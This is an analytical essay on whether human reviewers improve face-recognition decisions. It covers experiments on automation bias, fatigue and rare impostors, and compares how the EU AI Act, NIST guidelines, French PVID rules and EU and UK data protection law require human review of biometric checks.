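When Phillips and colleagues averaged only the people above the cut-off and left the other cases to the network, mean accuracy rose to 0.969. They found the cut-off using the same data on which they measured this gain, so a bank copying the method should expect a smaller gain. The bank would also need to find its own cut-off, because it depends on the images and the algorithm.

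In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered around the most confident ratings. This matters when ratings are simply averaged, because a more confident rating moves the average further, whether or not it is right.

Better algorithms have reduced what a human partner can add. The 2018 study's lead author said at the time that the best algorithm of three years earlier would only have matched an average untrained student. NIST found that software became 20 times better at searching a database between 2014 and 2018. The leading algorithms now reject hardly any genuine mugshot pairs when set to accept one pair of strangers in 100,000. The Sydney officers' 14% is not directly comparable, because their test used wrong photographs chosen for their resemblance,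 but the difference is so large that few reviewers could improve on such an algorithm with good photographs. Reviewers have more room to improve on the algorithm with unattended kiosk pictures, on which even the best one makes far more mistakes. People also find poor images harder, so an organisation has to test whether its own reviewers help with them.

Averaging also differs from what most rules mean by human review, because the reviewer contributes a rating but cannot overrule the result. The gain in accuracy depends partly on that restriction.

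### When the reviewer sees the software's answer

A reviewer at a bank usually sees the software's verdict next to the two faces and then confirms or overturns it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how such a verdict affects the person's judgement. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and excluded 33 who had failed a check using celebrity photographs. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and were told that a computer or another person had made that judgement. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels were unrelated to the correct answers.

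| Label on the pair | Genuine pairs not accepted | Impostor pairs accepted | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 28% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 34% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If $H$ is the share of genuine pairs that people accept, $F$ the share of impostor pairs they accept, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

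$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, did not differ reliably between the three conditions, so the volunteers were still looking at the faces. The labels changed the criterion, $c$, which is similar to a reviewer's decision threshold. A "same person" label lowered it and a "different people" label raised it. Labels from a computer and from a person had the same effect, although the volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people than computers.

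The label makes the reviewer more likely to accept an impostor the software has accepted, and more likely to refuse a genuine customer it has refused. The reviewer therefore makes more mistakes in the cases that review is supposed to correct. This is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other information contradicts it.

Other experiments suggest that the bias is hard to avoid. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) used labels that were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. Participants followed the labels even when told to ignore them. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people rely on the algorithm more when a mask hides part of the face.

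In all of these experiments the label was invented. With real, accurate software, following the verdict would usually be sensible, but people often don't. In five experiments, the psychologists Carragher and Hancock gave participants an algorithm that was more than 90% accurate and told them its exact accuracy. According to the summary in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), most people did better with the algorithm than without it, but the average person using it did far worse than the algorithm alone. Participants missed its errors and overturned many of its correct decisions.

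Mueller and colleagues then tested what happens when the software makes no errors. They showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of male faces, of which 16 were mismatches, and told them that the software had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. It was right about every pair, so anyone who copied its answers would have scored 100%, but nobody scored that high. Half the participants saw the software's similarity score and the other half saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match", which made them more likely to miss an impostor.

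The participants were online volunteers, and letting an impostor through harmed no one. Border or bank staff might be more careful, but the passport officers' results are a reason not to assume so.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used software that was right about 93% of the time. In their first experiment, 94 participants in Germany judged 192 pairs. They were about 19% more accurate when the software was right than when it was wrong, and when it was wrong they were less accurate than with no software. Telling them the software was 95% or 70% accurate made no reliable difference. In another experiment, with 75 people, adding a similarity percentage to the software's verdict raised average accuracy by about 1% but did not protect against the software's mistakes.

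The average participant in the first experiment did not beat the software, but 30 of the 94 beat it without help, and up to 40 beat it with its advice. This software was much weaker than the leading algorithms. A bank using a weak algorithm could find and hire many people who outperform it. Participants saw wrong advice on only 14 of the pairs, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

People and software also tend to find the same pairs difficult. In another experiment by Mueller and colleagues, 111 people who saw no software output rated how similar the faces in each pair looked. On genuine pairs, their average ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.54. Averaging smooths out individual differences, so a single reviewer's ratings would probably correlate less strongly. Howard and colleagues think some algorithm errors will be hard for people to detect because people and algorithms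 may rely on similar facial features. Reviewers are more likely to catch errors that look obviously wrong to a person, such as a match between two people who appear to be of different sexes.

### Rare impostors and long shifts

In most experiments, half the pairs show two different people, whereas most people who use a bank's app are who they claim to be. Mueller and colleagues report that in Papesh and Goldinger's study, people missed 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when a tenth were. White and colleagues cite an estimate that only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and warn that the officers they tested may perform worse at work than on the test.

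This low-prevalence effect can come from sound reasoning as well as carelessness. If almost everyone is genuine, a doubtful pair is probably genuine too, so a reviewer who answers "same" will be right most often. That reviewer will have excellent overall accuracy but catch few impostors. Accuracy across the whole queue is therefore a very poor measure of security.

Researchers disagree about how much reviewers' accuracy falls when mismatches are rare. Kokje and colleagues gave 78 people blocks in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. People leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare, but their accuracy did not fall significantly. However, each block had only 40 pairs, so the 10% and 5% blocks contained just four and two mismatches, too few to rule out a substantial fall. Unlike Kokje's team, Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether each answer was right, which would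 quickly teach them how rare mismatches were.

These conditions are worst for an employee who checks every selfie. A review band, which refers only doubtful cases, saves hours and should also improve the conditions by raising the share of impostors among the faces the reviewer sees.

Fatigue makes reviewers less accurate. Fysh and Bindemann cite studies in which people became considerably worse at spotting mismatches over one long session, and also when they had to hurry. *Face matching in a long task* reports that neither enforced rest nor moving to another desk kept accuracy up. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people also rely more on the software when they are hurried. A reviewer with a long queue and a few seconds for each case will therefore add less and less of their own judgement, while the customer still has to wait for the review.

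### When a reviewer adds accuracy

A reviewer with the final say improves the results only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets ten wrong. A reviewer who corrects all ten but also overturns 2% of the right decisions leaves about 20 errors, twice as many as before. If the software had got 300 wrong, the same reviewer would leave 14. Nobody corrects every error, but the example shows why the same person can be useful when reviewing only doubtful cases and harmful when checking everything.

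To improve accuracy by comparing faces, a reviewer should be at least about as good as the software on the kind of images the bank sends for review. Only a test can show this, because neither years of service nor a training certificate predicts it. Reviewers are also more likely to help if they record a judgement before they see the software's result. The bank can then average the two judgements or look more closely at cases where they differ.

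Knowing a person well can make up for a lack of special talent for matching faces. If an employee loses the phone she uses to log in, the help desk may not know her, but her manager knows her face well. For a workplace account, a colleague who knows the employee is probably a much better judge of a doubtful picture than a trained stranger, though a bank seldom has anyone who knows the customer this well.

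A reviewer can also add accuracy by using evidence that the software does not have, such as an account history or a phone call to the customer on a number she registered years ago. Participants in these experiments saw only faces, so their poor results should not count against reviewers who investigate a case. The results do count against a rule that requires someone to look at the two pictures again without any other evidence.

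The experiments also used genuine photographs, so a good score is not evidence that a reviewer can spot a morph or a generated face. ID.me's experience with deepfakes on video calls suggests that many reviewers cannot, at least without tools.

Reviewers are most likely to reduce accuracy when the photographs are good, the algorithm is among the best and the staff are ordinary employees who have not been tested. Under those conditions, a reviewer who disagrees with the software will usually be wrong. Pressure to clear the queue will make reviewers disagree less often, but it will also make them more likely to approve the few cases the software got wrong.

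## Rules that depend on the kind of matching

Whether human review helps depends on the images, the software and the reviewer. The EU's AI Act and NIST's identity guidelines use simpler tests for when to require it. Both require people to check the results of some database searches, but neither requires human review when a one-to-one check rejects someone. They define the searches differently, so the same system can require human review under one and not the other.

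### Two people for remote identification

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of all systems that it classifies as high-risk (Article 14). For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm an identification before an organisation acts on it.

Under this rule, an EU supermarket that used ceiling cameras to match shoppers with a watchlist would need both confirmations before staff approached anyone, assuming data protection law allowed the cameras. The rule might not have helped the men whom Sainsbury's staff ordered out of its London stores, because Article 14(5) covers the identification but not what staff do afterwards on the shop floor, where the companies say both mistakes happened.

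A second reviewer catches more false matches but also rejects more true ones. If two reviewers judged independently and made errors at the rates of the Sydney passport officers, both would accept about 2% of the wrong photographs, compared with 14% for a single reviewer, and at least one would reject about 12% of the right ones, compared with 6%. But both reviewers see the same images and know that the software has reported a match, so their errors will overlap and the second reviewer will change both rates by less than this.

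The trade-off suits a watchlist search, because if the reviewers fail to confirm the match, the shopper carries on shopping. In authentication, a failure to confirm locks the customer out. A bank that copied Article 14(5) into its selfie check would stop more impostors but also turn away more genuine customers. The rule would not help customers whom the software had already refused, because they have no match to confirm.

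Under the Act, the two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The general duty of oversight remains, but the exception covers the uses in which a false match is most likely to lead to arrest or detention.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (published on EUR-Lex) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change Article 14 or Annex III.

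Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A supermarket that installs its cameras in November 2027 could therefore run them for years without the two reviewers. Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

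### Why verification is outside the rule

Point 1(a) of Annex III makes remote biometric identification high-risk but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates the difference with a passport gate. A gate that compares a traveller's face with the picture on the passport's chip performs verification and is not high-risk under this point. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, such as one held by Interpol, it performs remote identification.

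The European Commission's information website for the Act gives more examples of uses outside the category, including unlocking a phone, logging in to a bank account, checking who is sitting an online exam, and comparing a driver's fingerprint with the one on an ID card at the roadside. Article 14(5) therefore does not require a human to review the case of the bank customer who lost her phone. Unless her bank's system is high-risk for some other reason, the Act also gives her no right to an explanation of the decision and does not require the bank to provide human oversight.

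According to Recital 17, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, verification is excluded because it is likely to have a "minor impact" on fundamental rights compared with remote identification, which can process the biometric data of many people without their active involvement. The Commission treats remote identification as high-risk because people who feel watched may stay away from meetings and protests, and because inaccurate systems may discriminate by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. The concern about surveillance hardly applies to someone taking a selfie to get into her own account, but the concern about discriminatory errors applies to her as much as to a person on a street camera.

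A company cannot take a system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category simply by promising that someone will check its results. The European Commission treats the system's intended purpose as decisive, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. Otherwise, a company could avoid the Act's human oversight requirement by adding a reviewer. The Act does allow exemptions for systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or only improve work that a person has already finished, provided that they do not profile people. A person's role can serve as evidence that a system fits one of these exemptions. By contrast, meaningful human involvement can itself take a decision outside Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

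Conversely, a bank's selfie check does not become high-risk when the bank removes every employee from it, because its purpose is still verification.

All of this guidance could change, because it comes from a draft that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Addleshaw Goddard points out that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The firm still expects national regulators to follow it.

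### What counts as active involvement

Under the Act, a system does remote biometric identification if its purpose is to identify people, it compares their biometric data with a reference database, and it does so without their active involvement. The European Commission thinks people are actively involved only if they take part, for example by consciously stepping up to a sensor, and not if they merely know about a camera. A metro passenger who presents her face at a ticket barrier is actively involved, but a passenger filmed by a ceiling camera on the platform is not.

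This test excludes some one-to-many searches. In one of the Commission's examples, a camera at the entrance to a power plant compares each arrival with a database of everyone allowed inside to find out which employee, if any, is at the door. The Commission places this search outside the rule because the employee has presented herself to the camera.

A person can be actively involved without having a free choice. When the police photograph a suspect in custody and then search for the suspect in a database of faces, the suspect counts as actively involved under the Commission's draft. The search is therefore not remote, and the two-person rule does not apply.

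Another example is a corridor that recognises registered visitors as they walk through it to a concert, while staff or automatic doors turn back everyone else. The Commission reasons that people who registered are taking part. It does not explain how this applies to people who never registered, although the system has to capture and compare their faces to reject them.

The Commission's watchlist examples are hard to reconcile. The passport gate counts as remote identification when it also searches a criminal database. But a stadium entrance that searches a list of banned fans does not, and neither does a scanner that checks visitors to a fenced-off city square against a terrorism watchlist. The Commission excludes these two because people step in front of the device to get in, but travellers at a passport gate do the same. Perhaps the difference is that travellers present themselves for a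 passport check and take no part in the criminal search, whereas visitors to the square have read notices about biometric checks. However, the Commission also holds that informing people does not by itself make them involved.

The final guidelines need to settle this, because banks could face the same question. A bank that compares a customer's login selfie with her own reference and also searches a list of known fraudsters resembles the passport gate, but if it tells her about both checks beforehand, it is more like the stadium.

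### NIST's rule for duplicate searches

NIST's manual review rule depends on the type of search, whether or not the person is taking part. It appears in the volume on identity proofing by Temoshok and colleagues, which provides guidance for US federal agencies and for the companies that prove people's identities. Other organisations may use it voluntarily. Section 3.11 limits differences between demographic groups and requires providers that collect biometrics remotely to let through fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks. It also sets three limits on matching errors:

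| Type of matching | Measure | Worst rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | FMR | 1 in 10,000 |
| One-to-one | FNMR | 1 in 100 |
| One-to-many | FPIR | 1 in 1,000 |

A provider may search its database to find out whether an applicant is already enrolled, possibly under another name. If the search finds a match, the provider must not decline the enrolment until a manual review has confirmed that the match is correct. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of a false match between twins who submit photographs for separate accounts.

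The limit for searches is much stricter than it looks because, when false matches are rare, the FPIR is roughly the FMR multiplied by the number of people in the database. A provider with a million people enrolled therefore needs an FMR of about 1 in a billion to meet the limit. NIST also requires the test database to be at least 90% of the current or intended size. A provider that tested on a tenth of its database would see only about a tenth of the false positives that the full database would produce.

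Even at the permitted rate, many of the alerts could be wrong. Suppose a million people apply, 1,000 of them already have an account under another name, and the search finds all 1,000. It could also wrongly flag up to about 1,000 other applicants, so up to about half of the alerts would be for innocent people. A reviewer has a good chance of improving on that, especially if they can ask for documents as well as compare faces.

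The same million applicants could produce up to 10,000 false non-matches in one-to-one checks, and NIST requires no manual review of those, so the mandatory review covers the smaller group. The difference is partly justified because an applicant who took a bad selfie can take another, whereas someone whose twin is already enrolled will match the twin every time. But retries don't help an applicant whose passport picture is out of date.

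These applicants do get redress under section 3.6. Providers must offer a way to resolve complaints about failures, delays and difficulties in proofing. It must be easy to find and use, and providers must assess how well it works. Section 3.6 sets no deadline, so a provider could take weeks to answer a complaint from someone who needs her benefits now. It also does not require a person to examine the failed match.

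NIST's earlier draft required providers to offer applicants a trusted referee after a failed biometric comparison. In the final version, Temoshok and colleagues only recommend offering one, as they do when a provider cannot find an applicant in its records. This removes the inconsistency ID.me complained about, but it also removes the only requirement to offer a person's help after a failed match.

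If an applicant fails a fraud check, the provider must offer redress and should offer a trusted referee. The referee must receive a summary of what went wrong. Providers should also add manual reviews to deepfake detection software, since it makes mistakes too.

NIST relies partly on victims to detect wrongful acceptances. After a successful proofing, the provider must send a notice to a confirmed address or phone number, with instructions for anyone who did not take part. A victim may learn from the notice that a thief has used her identity, but only if it reaches her and not the thief.

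### Where the two tests disagree

The table applies both tests to examples from the Commission's draft. NIST's duty covers only enrolment, so the last column shows what would happen if a regulator applied the same reasoning to every one-to-many search.

| Situation | Matching | Remote identification under the EU draft? | Covered by a rule on one-to-many searches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie to log in to a bank | One-to-one | No | No |
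| Passport gate checks the face against the chip | One-to-one | No | No |
| The same gate also searches a criminal database | One-to-many | Yes | Yes |
| Power plant door searches a database of permitted staff | One-to-many | No | Yes |
| Stadium entrance searches a list of banned fans | One-to-many | No | Yes |
| Police search for a suspect photographed in custody | One-to-many | No | Yes |
| Stadium searches CCTV images after an incident | One-to-many | Yes | Yes |

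The tests give different results when people present themselves for a database search. An employee's cooperation at the power plant makes the check less intrusive and probably produces better pictures, but it does not remove the extra risk of false matches from searching a database. Suppose the plant has 5,000 permitted staff and the system is set to NIST's one-to-one limit, an FMR of 1 in 10,000. If the comparisons were independent, the door would open for about 39% of strangers. A sensible owner would set a much higher threshold, but the system would then refuse more of the permitted staff.

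When a bank runs a duplicate search on an applicant, she has taken the selfie herself and agreed to the search, so the AI Act's two-person rule probably does not apply. But the bank may still wrongly conclude that she is a fraudster with a second account, and her consent does not make that mistake less likely or less serious. NIST's test is therefore better for a drafter who wants to prevent errors.

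The EU's test is better for controlling surveillance because it focuses on people who may not know they are being searched for and so cannot object. A drafter who wants wider coverage could require review for every one-to-many search and add a second reviewer when the person was not involved. This rule would still not cover a customer who fails a one-to-one check.

### Rules that put people into one-to-one checks

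France requires human review in a type of one-to-one check that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, runs a scheme called PVID for companies that verify identities remotely. Version 1.1 of the scheme's rules is available in English as ANSSI's *Remote identity verification service providers* (2021). *What is a Remote Identity Verification Provider (PVID)?*, from the certification body LSTI, describes the two stages of verification under this version. Software reads the document, compares the faces and checks that a live person is present. Human experts specially trained in document fraud then carry out a final check. The aim is to make remote identity checks as reliable as a meeting in person.

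The scheme's main purpose is to keep impostors out. ANSSI lists deepfakes, masks, injected data and repeated mass attempts at identity theft among the threats. The scheme makes sense for identity proofing, where a wrong acceptance has lasting effects. Its reviewers also examine documents, so they have evidence beyond the two faces.

On the other hand, experts who check every application under the French scheme will rarely see an impostor, which makes mismatches easier to miss. The scheme's rules date from March 2021, and faked video has improved a great deal since then. ID.me's agents often missed deepfakes without tools to help them, so the French scheme depends on its software to catch the fakes its experts cannot see. Applying the scheme to every bank login would cost far more, and each decision would matter less than one made at enrolment.

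The European standards body ETSI takes a more flexible approach in TS 119 461, its technical specification on identity proofing for services such as electronic signatures. The specification sets separate requirements for proofing by staff, by software and by both together, so a provider can automate the process if it meets the requirements for software. This allows providers to use software that outperforms human reviewers, but applicants cannot assume that a person has looked at their case.

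The Schengen Borders Code, which governs the external borders of Europe's passport-free area, requires border guards to supervise automated gates and take over when a gate cannot confirm who a traveller is. Only an authority with the power under national law, not the gate, can refuse someone entry to the country, and it must give reasons in a decision that the traveller can appeal.

The borders code guarantees a human check to travellers whom a passport gate rejects, although the AI Act does not require a human to check the gate's face match. Providing this check costs relatively little because most travellers pass through without help and the guards are already there. A bank without branches would have to set up a human review service, and its customers might wait much longer for a check.

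### Whether the impact is minor

Recital 17 says verification is likely to have a minor impact compared with scanning crowds, and for many uses that is fair. If a phone doesn't recognise its owner, she loses a few seconds typing her passcode. If an office door doesn't open for an employee, he can usually go to reception.

But the checks in Jharkhand's ration shops, on Pa Edrissa Manjang's courier app and in the American unemployment system were also one-to-one, and people who failed them could lose food, work or income. Knowing about the checks and taking part in them did little to protect these people.

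Verification can also be large in scale. The Jharkhand experiment covered millions of people, more than many camera networks ever will. Verification at a ration shop differs from verification on a phone in whether the person has another way to get what she needs, and how soon she can get it. The exclusion in Annex III applies regardless of either factor.

The Act could still apply to some of these systems because Annex III also lists software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. According to the European Commission, several AI components count as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. If a benefits agency built a face check into its eligibility software, all of the software, including the face check, might therefore be high-risk.

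A face check on the agency's login page would probably be exempt. The Commission allows exemptions for procedural components that are genuinely separable and do not materially influence how the agency examines a case. The login check arguably qualifies because it does not affect how anyone examines the claim, but it can stop the claimant from making one. A courier platform raises a similar problem under the Act's employment heading. If its software closes couriers' accounts after failed selfie checks, it ends their work, even if the supplier sold it only to confirm their identity.

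Making all verification high-risk would be a poor solution, because phone makers and office landlords would face duties intended for much more harmful systems. The Commission could instead add a narrower use to Annex III, if the addition meets the Act's conditions for changing the list. That use could cover checks that control access to an essential service when the person has no equally quick alternative.

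Adding it would require human oversight and create a right to an explanation, but would not bring in the two-person rule, which applies only to remote identification. Human oversight under Article 14 also mainly concerns whether people can monitor and override the system, and does not entitle a claimant to have a person review her refusal. A legislator who wants to give her that right would need to write it separately, as the EU has done for travellers at its borders.

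## Rules that depend on the effect of the decision

Data protection law comes closer to giving the benefits claimant a right to human review of the refusal. Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to a one-to-one check as well as to a database search, because it depends on whether a human took part in the decision and how the decision affects the person concerned. Courts have interpreted it mainly in disputes about credit scores and gig work, so applying it to a failed selfie check involves some inference.

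### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice read this as a prohibition in principle, so a bank must comply even if no customer invokes the right.

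The main dispute in that case was whether the credit score counted as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, which would not have made a decision, or from the lender, which would not usually know how the agency had calculated the score.

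A similarity score can work in the same way. If a bank employee signs every refusal but always turns away customers who score below the threshold, then on the Court's reasoning the score has determined the outcome before she signs. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA was an independent company forecasting whether people would pay, whereas a face-matching supplier usually works on the bank's instructions. In that case, the bank is responsible for both the score and the refusal. The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", but according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

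The next question is whether the decision was *solely automated*. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its risk team had reviewed the cases, but the court found this involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown that the employees were qualified to make such judgements. Two years earlier, a lower court had accepted Uber's account of the same process, so the outcome can depend on how much evidence the company produces about what its reviewers did.

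When a bank uses a review band, its employees decide the doubtful cases, but software alone still refuses everyone who scores below the band. Article 22 can apply to those refusals, however carefully the bank reviews the doubtful cases.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract or denying a benefit. The GDPR does not define "similarly significant" effects, but its preamble gives the examples of online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit. Losing access to an account or a job could be as serious as either.

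If the decision passes all these tests, the organisation can make it automatically only under one of three exceptions: doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

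These exceptions are narrower for biometric data. The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone uniquely as a special category, along with data about health and religious beliefs. Under Article 22(4), an automated decision may use special category data only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a contract is not enough.

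Consent must also be freely given. If a selfie is the only way for a customer to get back into her account, she has no real choice, and her consent is probably invalid. A bank that relies on consent therefore needs a fallback route for the automated check to be lawful.

### Three refusals

The table applies these steps to a phone that does not unlock, a bank account its owner cannot recover, and a courier whose app bars him from working after a failed selfie check.

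| Step | Phone | Bank account | Courier's shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Doubtful | Yes, at least once retries have failed | Yes |
| Is it solely automated? | Yes | Yes, unless an employee really decides | Depends on what the reviewer did |
| Is the effect significant? | Hardly ever | Probably, if she can't reach her money in time | Yes, unless the block is very short |
| Which exception could apply? | None needed | Explicit consent, with another route available | Probably none without a specific law |
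| What follows? | No right to a human | A human on request | A human before the decision |

Unlocking a phone by face is the easiest case. The matching usually happens on the device, so there may be no organisation processing the owner's face, and she can type her passcode instead. The case is less clear if a disability prevents her from entering a passcode, or if her employer accepts only the phone's face check for access to work.

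How significantly the refusal affects the bank customer depends largely on how long she stays locked out. An afternoon's delay before she visits a branch is probably not significant, but a week without access probably is, especially if her rent is due. The same refusal could therefore fall under Article 22 for one customer and not for another, and the software cannot distinguish the two cases.

It is also unclear when the decision occurs. If every failed selfie counts as a decision, the bank could have to provide human intervention for a customer who blinked. But if only a final refusal counts, a bank that allows endless retries might never make a decision, and the customer would still have no access. A drafter can avoid both problems by setting a number of failures, or a length of time, after which the refusal counts as a decision.

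A courier has a stronger claim that the decision has a serious effect, because losing shifts means losing income. Consent is a weaker basis for the check, because a worker who needs those shifts can rarely refuse the selfie freely, and data protection regulators are generally sceptical of consent at work for this reason. Unless a specific law authorises the automated decision, it is safest for the platform to have a person decide before it bars anyone. That person's role could then be disputed. Had the Amsterdam court's approach been applied to Pa Edrissa Manjang's dispute with Uber, the company would have had to show that its reviewer did more than confirm the software's result.

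### What a refused customer can find out

Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what caused it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated their creditworthiness as too low. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable.

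Telling a customer only "Your selfie did not match" would hardly meet this standard. The bank could more usefully say that her reference photograph is nine years old, her selfie was dark, and a brighter picture would probably have passed. It can check the last point by running another picture through the software, even if nobody can say which part of her face lowered the score.

The bank will worry that an explanation would also help an impostor. In a similar conflict over trade secrets, the Court ruled that the company must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A bank could argue for the same procedure when an explanation would reveal its defences against fraud. Refusing to explain anything at all would be harder to justify.

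This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions under Article 22. If a company adds a reviewer and persuades a court that the decision is no longer solely automated, it may escape both the prohibition and the duty to explain. This gives companies an incentive to overstate their reviewers' influence, so courts have good reason to demand evidence of it.

### The UK's stricter rule for biometrics

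The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. For most personal data, an organisation may now make significant decisions this way without relying on one of the old exceptions, as long as it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

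Article 22B keeps the stricter approach for special category data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. An organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or be required or authorised by law. The restriction applies even if the decision is based only partly on special category data, so a bank cannot avoid it by combining the face score with the customer's location and device history.

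A UK bank would struggle to justify its selfie check on the ground that preventing fraud serves the public interest. The UK's list of public interests includes preventing unlawful acts, but that condition is meant for cases in which asking for consent would defeat the purpose, and a customer who takes the selfie herself could probably be asked without defeating it.

Whether the stricter rule applies depends on the type of data, not the harm. If a bank locks a customer out because her face did not match, it needs her consent or a public interest justification. If it locks her out for just as long because her phone and location looked suspicious, the looser rule will usually apply. The distinction makes sense as protection for sensitive data, since a customer can change a stolen password but not her face, but it is arbitrary for someone who can't pay her rent because she is locked out.

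The ICO published its interpretation of the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft on 31 March. The consultation closed on 29 May, but the guidance was still marked as a draft on the ICO's website in mid-June, so anyone relying on it should check for a final version. The ICO plans to use the guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, which could override parts of the ICO's interpretation.

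The draft takes a broad view of what a decision is, but Inside Privacy reports that it excludes systems that merely apply rules a human has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. A bank could not convincingly argue that its decision threshold is such a rule, because the software first has to estimate how alike two faces are, whereas a card reader only has to recognise the type of card. The ICO also says that designing or building a system does not count as human involvement, because that work happens before any real decision. By the same logic, choosing the threshold does not count as reviewing anyone's case.

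The ICO gives the example of an automated decision to freeze a bank account, which may have a significant effect on some customers but not others. It encourages organisations to give everyone the Article 22C safeguards unless they are confident that they can tell the two groups apart. A bank can seldom do this when a customer fails a selfie check during account recovery, so it should offer human review on request to every customer who fails.

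The ICO has also found that organisations misjudge their own systems. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for a report on recruitment, published on the same day as the draft. Many described their tools as support for human decisions, but often no human was meaningfully involved. Employers took part voluntarily, so the report can't show how common the problem is across the economy.

### Changes under negotiation in the EU

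In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Two of the amendments concern automated biometric checks.

One proposal would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR to set out when automated decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

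The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, resisted the first part. An early compromise text dropped the changes to Article 22's structure, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's draft mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appears to take a middle course. Its recital 38 describes Article 22 as a right, but also accepts that the contract exception can apply even when a human could make the decision. Where several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

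In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) objects that the Council cuts the articles and expands the recitals, leaving more to regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind anyone by themselves, so he has a point about certainty. The dispute matters less for face checks, because a bank still couldn't use the contract exception for a decision based on biometric data unless the final law also changes Article 22(4).

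The other amendment would have a more direct effect, because it would add an exception to the general ban on processing special category data. The exception would cover biometric verification in which the person has sole control of the biometric data or of the means needed for the comparison. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) gives the example of data stored only on the person's device. Another example is encrypted data that the organisation holds but only the person has the key to decrypt. The June draft adds that the organisation should not be technically able to read the decrypted data and should prefer methods without biometrics where possible.

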